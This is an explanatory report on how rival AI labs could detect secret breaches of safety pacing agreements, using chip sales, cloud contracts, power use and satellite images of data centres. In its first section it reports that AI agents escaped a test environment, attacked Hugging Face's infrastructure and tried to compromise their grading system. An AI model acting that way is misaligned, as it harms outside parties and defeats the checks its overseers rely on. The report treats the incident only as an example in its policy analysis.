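# Detecting secret breaches of safety agreements among competing AI labs

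## What labs might agree to, and what a secret breach is

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) describes these models as the most advanced yet made, able to reason through complex problems, write software and power agents that use digital tools. The companies compete hard, and since the summer of 2026 several of their leaders have said publicly that the race is going too fast. If they agreed to slow down or follow common safety rules, a lab that secretly broke the agreement could gain on those that kept it, so each would need a way to tell whether the others were complying.

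A training run is a long computation that produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well. It includes any later reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the lab's software rewards successful attempts. Inference is running a finished model, for customers or for the lab itself. Both use compute, which means processing capacity or the amount of calculation done with it. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so 10,000 of them running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Labs own many types of chips, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. The same chips can often do both training and inference, so observers can't tell which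 is happening just from seeing a building full of them.

### Four kinds of agreement

Under a pause, the parties stop specified capability work for a time. They might agree, for instance, that nobody starts pretraining a new model before a certain date (pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of a training run). A lab would breach this if it started a run before then in a rented data centre and told everyone the machines were serving customers.

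A compute cap limits the FLOP in a training run, or the number of chips a party may use for it. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP. A lab declares a run of 8 × 10^25, then puts the same model through a further 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning and records the extra work as a separate experiment. The total is 1.3 × 10^26, which is 30% over the limit, although each part is under it.

A capability cap limits what a model can do, as measured by agreed tests. A lab could cheat by giving the testers an early, weaker version of a model and keeping the finished one for its own researchers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers capability caps to compute caps. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants regulators to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He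 has not proposed values for the thresholds.

The last kind, a process standard, is a rule about how a lab must work. Amodei has also proposed one of these, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a lab could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except in safety work. A lab would breach it by using the model to develop its successor on the third day, under a project name that suggested safety research.

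What the labs agree to determines where evidence of a breach would be found. A secret training run needs chips and electricity, while misuse of a waiting period may leave only entries in an internal log.

### Secret defection and its neighbours

Secret defection means breaking an agreement while claiming to keep it. The claim matters as much as the breach. A lab that announces it is leaving a pause may do its rivals real harm, but they know it has left and can drop their own restraint the same day.

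A lab can also openly weaken its own policy. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and has set itself a 14-day wait after training each new model before using it for capability research on the next. Amodei presents such measures as experiments, without committing to them permanently. Anthropic could drop the 14-day wait next spring without deceiving anyone, as long as it said so. If it dropped the wait but still claimed to observe it, it would be lying about its own policy, but this would be secret defection only if other labs had accepted the same rule in return.

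Accidents are harder to classify. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an internal OpenAI research model, escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and they also tried to compromise the system that was grading them. If the labs had already agreed to stop their models from hacking outsiders, OpenAI would have broken the agreement without deciding to cheat. Such an accident becomes secret defection if the lab finds out and hides it. OpenAI gave a public account of what its models had done, which The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises. A rival may find it hard to tell a concealed accident from a deliberate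 breach.

Anyone watching for breaches can make two kinds of error: missing a breach that happened, or raising a false alarm about one that didn't. For example, a lab's electricity use might jump because a new product is popular, and a competitor might conclude that the lab has begun a forbidden training run. Watchers who require less evidence before accusing a lab will miss fewer breaches but accuse more innocent labs. They need better evidence to reduce both errors at once.

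Even if a breach is discovered, it may be discovered too late. Detection lag is the time from the start of a breach until the other parties have evidence they can act on. If they hear a rumour in the second week but don't get a document they can act on until the ninth, the lag is nine weeks. If the lab broke a 14-day waiting period on its first day, the others would have that evidence seven weeks after the period ended. With a 90-day period, they would still have almost four weeks left. More generally, the response window is the time in which the others can answer a breach before it gives a lasting advantage. Monitoring is adequate verification if it finds any breach large enough to matter in time to deny the cheater its benefit, even if it misses trivial ones.

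### What exists as of December 2026

In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people had signed by the end of the month, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and the tools do not yet exist. They did not call for a pause, and they disagree about much else. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants the labs to start designing mechanisms themselves before the government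 gets involved. The statement contains no company commitments that could be breached.

A fuller plan came on 12 September from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for his change of mind: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. By pacing he means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that third parties confirm it; training goes on. He set out three steps:

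1. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, independent assessors with continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

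He also ranked possible deals between governments by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. Testing models before release is harder to agree on, a speed limit on self-improving AI is harder still, and a full pause is the hardest.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with the call for pacing and said that OpenAI would also host embedded evaluators. He said AI progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could have been. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that this reply supports the argument without outlining a policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step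 Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. This restraint differs from Amodei's. A lab that trained at full speed and released nothing would satisfy Musk's version, but it might well violate a limit on the rate of progress. Monitors could not determine whether that lab was cheating until the parties had written down what they had agreed.

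On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control. Each company will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will make sure these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess whether they work, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

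The four layers set a process standard. They don't limit compute or capability, or set a date before which companies must hold off training. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they also don't provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Who receives the reports matters most for detection. They go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives the other signatories a right to see them, so a company could honour the Accord completely and still know nothing about what its competitors' auditors had found.

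The Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though its signatories call it "morally binding". Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that, because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission (a US consumer-protection and competition agency) could perhaps punish a lab that broke them. Like a rival lab, the agency would first need evidence of the breach.

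The deadlines came on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. By 31 December 2026, CNA reports, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company faces no penalty for missing these dates. Still, the timetable makes part of the Accord fairly easy to check, such as whether a company has an auditor under contract by 31 December. Outsiders will find it much harder to learn whether that auditor saw everything that mattered.

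No binding pause, compute cap or capability cap between frontier labs appears to exist as of early December 2026, so a secret breach of one is hypothetical for now. In October, the law firm Holland & Knight described pacing agreements as something companies might consider, but warned of an obstacle in US competition law. Under the Sherman Act, opponents could characterise a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, and existing exemptions give only partial protection. Amodei would like the government to grant waivers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objects that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind a waiver. Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before it addresses safety. Amodei has since turned to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a halt to AI development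 infeasible and undesirable, and outlines a law that would include speed limits.

### Why one lab's restraint depends on what it knows

Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence that a lab will sometimes hold back without any assurance about its rivals. But the delay is short, and Anthropic can end it at any time. Amodei does not think such gestures are enough, because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

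Some of that unwillingness has nothing to do with bad faith. Suppose a lab honestly prefers a joint slowdown to a race. In invented numbers, it values a slowdown that both it and its rival observe at 10, racing at 4 (whatever the rival does), and holding back alone at 0. If the lab estimates that its rival is keeping the agreement with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average, which beats racing only if p is above 0.4. If the lab instead values holding back alone at −10, because being left behind would be worse, the average becomes 10p − 10(1 − p), and p has to be above 0.7. The lab is as well-meaning as before, but it needs more confidence in its rival because a mistake would leave it worse off.

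The rival is making the same estimate about the lab, so a lab that keeps its word also has an interest in being able to prove it. Amodei sees this use for embedded evaluators, which he calls the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as expecting voluntary standard-setting among the companies to go better with such evaluators in place. A false alarm about the rival cheating can do harm by lowering p from 0.8 to 0.6, which in the second example would lead a lab that was content to comply to start racing.

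## Estimating a rival's compute from chip purchases and cloud contracts

A lab that trains through a pause or above a compute cap needs chips, and it usually has to buy or rent them from another company. Much of the paperwork is public, including suppliers' accounts, contract announcements and customs data, so rivals can study it without the lab's permission. They can estimate how many chips the lab has, and from this how much calculation the chips could do in a given time:

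FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach on average. It falls well short of 100%, because chips wait for data from one another and stop when something breaks. Suppose a lab runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 35% utilisation. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the total is

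100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as having the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Labs may well have done larger runs since, but data on closed models are limited after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

A lab's compute is easy to calculate once you know how many chips it has. To estimate that number, analysts start with chip makers' worldwide sales and work down to a single lab, making a new assumption at almost every step.

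### From chip sales to owners

Nvidia and AMD report their revenue every quarter. Epoch AI divides this revenue among the types of chip they sell, then uses average prices to convert it into chip counts. Nvidia has also disclosed some sales totals for its two recent generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell, which help check these estimates. The prices are a source of error. Epoch AI once found that its code had used higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made its chip counts too low.

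The next step is to estimate who bought the chips. Nvidia tells investors that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), but it doesn't give a figure for each. Epoch AI splits the total using financial analysts' estimates and compares the result with each company's capital spending. For example, Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, according to analysts' figures. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's products would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024, even though Meta was rapidly expanding its AI work. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised its 2025 estimate to about 13%.

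Large buyers also get discounts, so their share of Nvidia's chips is larger than their share of its revenue. If hyperscalers buy a fraction h of the chips and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, each dollar buys them (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With h = 0.5 and d = 0.10, that is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Ignoring the discount would therefore underestimate a hyperscaler's chip count by about 5%.

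Analysts have to count custom chips separately from Nvidia's. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and analysts infer how many it has from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. TPUs made up about 3.7 million of the 5.0 million H100-equivalents that Google owned at the end of 2025, so an analyst who looked only at Nvidia's sales would miss most of Google's computing power. Amazon has disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, but it hasn't published their specifications, so analysts have to estimate how much power they draw. Epoch AI's ownership data excludes the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own.

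Meta had an estimated 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 according to these methods, with a 90% interval of 1.9 to 2.8 million. Google's interval is 4.3 to 5.9 million. CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips), had about 850,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that the five hyperscalers together own more than 70% of the world's AI compute.

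*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the same data to show how much remains untraced. It reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners, counted as a group, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. The paper presents these figures as numbers of chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is probably lower.

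The breakdown by owner still describes the end of 2025 and is quickly going out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. These amount to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the computing power that all chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

Analysts can check the totals against customs and component data. By combining customs records with data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds because it can count only verified systems. Epoch AI also estimates how much of the world's advanced chip-making capacity, including special memory and packaging, goes to each of the main chip designers. If a designer's reported sales required more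 memory than it could have bought, the count would be wrong. But these data identify only the country that received the chips or the company that designed them, so analysts can't use them to distinguish OpenAI's chips from Anthropic's.

### From owners to labs

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so a search for OpenAI's purchases would find almost nothing. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* added estimates of the compute that five frontier labs use, regardless of who owns it.

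| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a rough estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A leaked estimate by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a rough estimate of the lab's share |
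| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about two large sites |

OpenAI has made the task easier by publishing the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year resemble the mix Nvidia sold that year. The estimate depends heavily on this mix. An H100, with its share of the surrounding equipment, needs about 1,450 watts. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. So 1.9 gigawatts would support 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100, and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200.

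The other way to estimate the size of a rented fleet is to divide annual cloud spending by the price of renting one H100-equivalent for a year, which is the hourly price times 8,760. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year and paying about $1.95 an hour per H100-equivalent, which gives a fleet of about 210,000. For OpenAI, the two methods nearly agree at the end of 2025, with 1.74 million H100-equivalents from power and 1.64 million from spending. A year earlier they were further apart, with 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending.

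An estimate based on cloud payments can also be wrong if the analyst assumes the wrong price. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI takes to be Blackwells equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. The price is therefore about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. An analyst who knew only the monthly payment and assumed the $1.34 an hour that Epoch AI uses for Meta's cloud contracts in 2025 would infer a fleet of 940,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times Epoch AI's figure. In a dispute over a compute cap, a mistake like this could easily cause a false alarm.

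Anthropic's row in the table uses a rival's estimate of its compute. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which is 74% of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's ($6.8 billion against $16.3 billion). Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's, or kept its accounts differently. Epoch AI found some support for the memo's figure at an Amazon campus in Indiana, which held Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s and which Epoch believes Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch uses the memo's figure but gives it a wide margin of error because OpenAI could be biased about a competitor.

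Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs share chips with the rest of their parent companies, so estimating their compute also requires estimating each lab's share. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of Google's 5.0 million H100-equivalents, or about 3.4 million, were installed and running at the end of 2025. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which makes 46% overall, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The true share could be from about a third to two thirds. Meta's frontier lab shares chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI calls its estimate of the split "pretty rough".

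Labs even rent from each other. Since May 2026 Anthropic has leased all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2 nearby. Anyone who counted those chips as SpaceXAI's would overestimate SpaceXAI's compute and underestimate Anthropic's. SpaceX knows exactly how much capacity it leases to Anthropic, so it has better information than any outside analyst.

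There is also some disagreement about what to count. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on machines that OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch AI leaves these machines out of OpenAI's total, and estimates that including them might raise it by up to 25%. Excluding them seems right for an agreement on training, as long as OpenAI can't reassign them.

### From a fleet to a training run

A lab uses its chips for many things besides training its next model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and development and inference in 2025. Even within research and development, experiments and other research used more compute in 2024 than final training runs did.

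These proportions come from reported figures for a whole year, but a lab can change them in any week. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 900,000 H100-equivalents. At 35% utilisation, those chips could do about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, 24 times the cap of 10^26 in the earlier example. OpenAI could therefore have stayed well within such a cap or far exceeded it with the same chips.

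An estimate of a lab's chip fleet can rule out a breach only if the lab has too few chips to commit one. Exceeding 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 37,000 H100s at 35% utilisation, so a start-up that rents 10,000 could not do it. But the lowest figure in the table, the bottom of SpaceXAI's interval, is about 16 times what a breach would need, so these estimates cannot rule out a breach by any lab listed.

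Speed and utilisation, the last two terms in the formula that an outsider has to guess, add further errors. An H100's peak speed depends on numerical precision, so it can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less exact 8-bit numbers. If the lab in the first example had trained in 8-bit, its 100,000 chips would have done about 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the same utilisation. An agreement that capped FLOP without specifying the precision would therefore leave room for a good-faith dispute over a factor of two. The 35% utilisation is an assumption, and Epoch AI doesn't model utilisation. At 25% the 16-bit total would be 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 45% it would be 3.5 × 10^26.

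### Why growth is easier to see than diversion

Suppose a lab has a million H100-equivalents and its rivals' estimate is off by 20%, or 200,000 chips. This error is fairly modest, since the upper ends of the intervals in the table are 24% to 65% above the central estimates. Now suppose the lab moves 50,000 chips from serving customers to a secret training run. That is only a quarter of the error in the estimate, but in 90 days those chips do about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 40% over the 10^26 cap.

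Even perfect purchase data would not reveal the diversion, because the lab has a million chips both before and after it.

Meta could give its frontier lab more compute without buying a chip or signing a contract. It had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents installed and running at the end of 2025. If it moved 5% of them from recommending posts to training, the lab would gain 86,000, enough for about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

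A fleet's growth is much easier to establish than its size. By the power method, OpenAI had between 276,000 and 485,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and between 1.25 and 2.19 million a year later, so its fleet almost certainly grew several times over. Some errors also cancel when comparing years. An analyst who overstates the compute per megawatt by 10% in both years still gets the same growth rate. Similarly, Epoch AI points out that uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales affects the estimates for all its customers together, so two companies' intervals can overlap even when it is fairly clear which has more compute.

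Records of chip purchases and cloud contracts are more useful for checking some agreements than others. They would be good evidence of a large breach if the labs had agreed not to expand their computing capacity by more than, say, 50% in a year. If the labs had instead agreed to limit the size of a training run, the records would mostly show that every lab had enough compute to exceed the limit, not whether any had done so.

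*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that a data centre keep a register of what its chips did. Verifiers would check the register, and the operator would then show that too few chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. Estimates of the lab's total chips would help establish how many chip-hours it had to account for. If a lab accounted for every hour of 800,000 chips but had bought a million, it would have to explain the other 200,000. Checking the register requires access to the machines, which purchase records can't provide.

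### Chips that escape the count

A lab could also try to keep extra chips out of the records. 50,000 H100s could easily go unnoticed among the 3.4 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI assigns to other owners. The lab could rent them instead of buying them, which would cost about $216 million for 90 days at $2 an hour each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the lease would be about 0.4% of its spending that year. If an intermediary signed the contract with a small cloud company, rivals would see only that the cloud company had found a customer.

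Chip smuggling into China shows how much resale can distort estimates based on chip purchases, even when governments are looking for it. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia compute reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. Its central estimate for official Chinese purchases of Nvidia compute since 2022 is only 400,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies. US prosecutors have accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of shipping at least $500 million worth of servers to China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia.

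These cases involve evading a government ban, whereas a US lab that broke a private agreement could probably get its extra chips legally. Using intermediaries would still work in much the same way, because sales data record the first buyer more reliably than the final user. Epoch AI points out that the smuggling estimate also excludes chips that stay outside China and serve Chinese customers over the internet. A lab that used a foreign cloud company through a partner would be similarly hard to trace.

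Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also rely on this concentration. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Governments could order these suppliers to register every chip and its destination. Competing labs can't require this, but each could allow its suppliers and cloud companies to confirm its orders to a common auditor. This would expose a lab that under-reported purchases in its own name, but not one that leased computing power in someone else's name.

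### From order to disclosure

Public contracts often reveal planned growth long before the chips arrive. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* describes an agreement that will give Anthropic about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two financial firms plan to enable more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. If those labs had agreed to limit their chip fleets, their rivals would have months or years to object.

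An announced contract is weak evidence of how much compute a lab is using today. Meta signed a deal with CoreWeave worth $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave reported $2 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Its two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, paid 45% and 20% of that, and no other customer paid more than 10%. Epoch AI therefore infers that Meta was spending at most $200 million a quarter, about a third of the full rate. An analyst who counted the whole contract from the day it was announced would have included chips Meta couldn't yet use.

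Delivered chips take time to install as well. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and Epoch AI assumes it takes between half a quarter and two quarters more before the chips are running. Because sales are growing so quickly, the length of this delay makes a large difference to the estimate. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million were in operation if the delay was one quarter, and only 12 million if it was two. During 2025, CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks, but overheating delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 by months.

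Chip sales appear in company accounts even later. Epoch AI noted this autumn that Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had recorded no Rubin sales in its latest reported quarter, which ended in July. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute each lab was using in December 2025. A lab that started a secret 90-day run on 1 January 2026 would have finished it more than five months before those estimates came out.

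## Finding data centres by their power, cooling and buildings

A lab can order chips through an intermediary, but observers can look for the data centre without knowing who bought them, because the chips need a building, electricity and cooling. A one-gigawatt site draws as much power as about a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By that measure, 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, would supply about 10,000 homes. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove.

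### Signs of a large site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image. Cooling units, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, sit around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row beside the building. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid.

Data centres take months or years to build, and satellites photograph every stage. Free Sentinel-2 satellite images are too coarse to show a fan, but they are taken often enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less show how many fans each cooling unit has.

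Public documents can also reveal data centres. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Gas turbines need one too. The applications often include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of large new customers can add details. Many of these documents appear before the computers are installed, so they may give rivals much earlier warning than chip sales do. But they describe plans, which can change. For example, Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

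Epoch AI used several of these clues to find an Amazon site in Mississippi. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, its researchers searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. Another time, while looking for a Meta site in a business park, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about. In both cases they already knew roughly where to look.

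### From fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power from its cooling equipment. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, predicts how much heat each unit can remove from its type, its size and its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power that the computing equipment uses, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI then converts IT power into a number of chips, much as it does with OpenAI's published power figures. For many servers, it multiplies the chips' power by 1.74 to account for the other equipment in the server, so 100 MW of IT power would support about 57,000 chips of 1,000 watts each.

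One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 MW. According to a permit, the towers handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Where possible, Epoch AI compares several sources. For the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

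Installed equipment may not be running yet. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* judges one building to be in operation because its cooling fans show coloured streaks in satellite images. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade leaves a streak. Heat is another clue. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building with a reported start date of October 2025. Drone images from March 2026 showed all its cooling equipment in place, but a thermal review found that it wasn't operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in showing that the monitoring works.

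Thermal images can't show what the machines are computing. SatVu (2025), another vendor, demonstrated its satellite on a large data centre in Texas that mines bitcoin, and could make out cooling systems and substations from their heat. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from other kinds.

Images also don't show who uses a data centre. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site's IT power at 237 MW and its computing capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents, but labels Google DeepMind's use of the site "speculative".

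As of 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW are missing. A lab could therefore have a site of 50,000 H100-equivalents missing from the catalogue without trying to hide it.

### How small a site can observers find?

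A determined search could probably find much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres nobody is trying to hide remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. Below that, detection becomes much harder because the cooling equipment starts to look ordinary.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a building this small would stand out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

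The table adds the time each site would need for a training run, assuming 10^15 FLOP per second per H100 and 35% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 33 days | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 11 months | 9 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 9 years | 91 years |

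A site at the threshold would thus take most of a year to break a cap of 10^26 FLOP, and its owner would have to keep the secret for that long. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about four and a half years. But a lab that already has a strong model could add 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, as in the earlier example, in about five and a half months. Under a pause, even the 33-day run would be a breach.

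The 10 MW threshold rests largely on one study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

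Four misses are too few to show where detection fails. A classifier that found half of all small data centres would still miss four out of four about 6% of the time. The sample also appears to have had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range, or the classifier might miss some sites a little above it. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of larger sites in the sample or say how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres. That error rate matters a great deal in a wide search, because wrongly flagging 1% of 100,000 ordinary buildings would produce 1,000 false suspects. They acknowledge that their threshold depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

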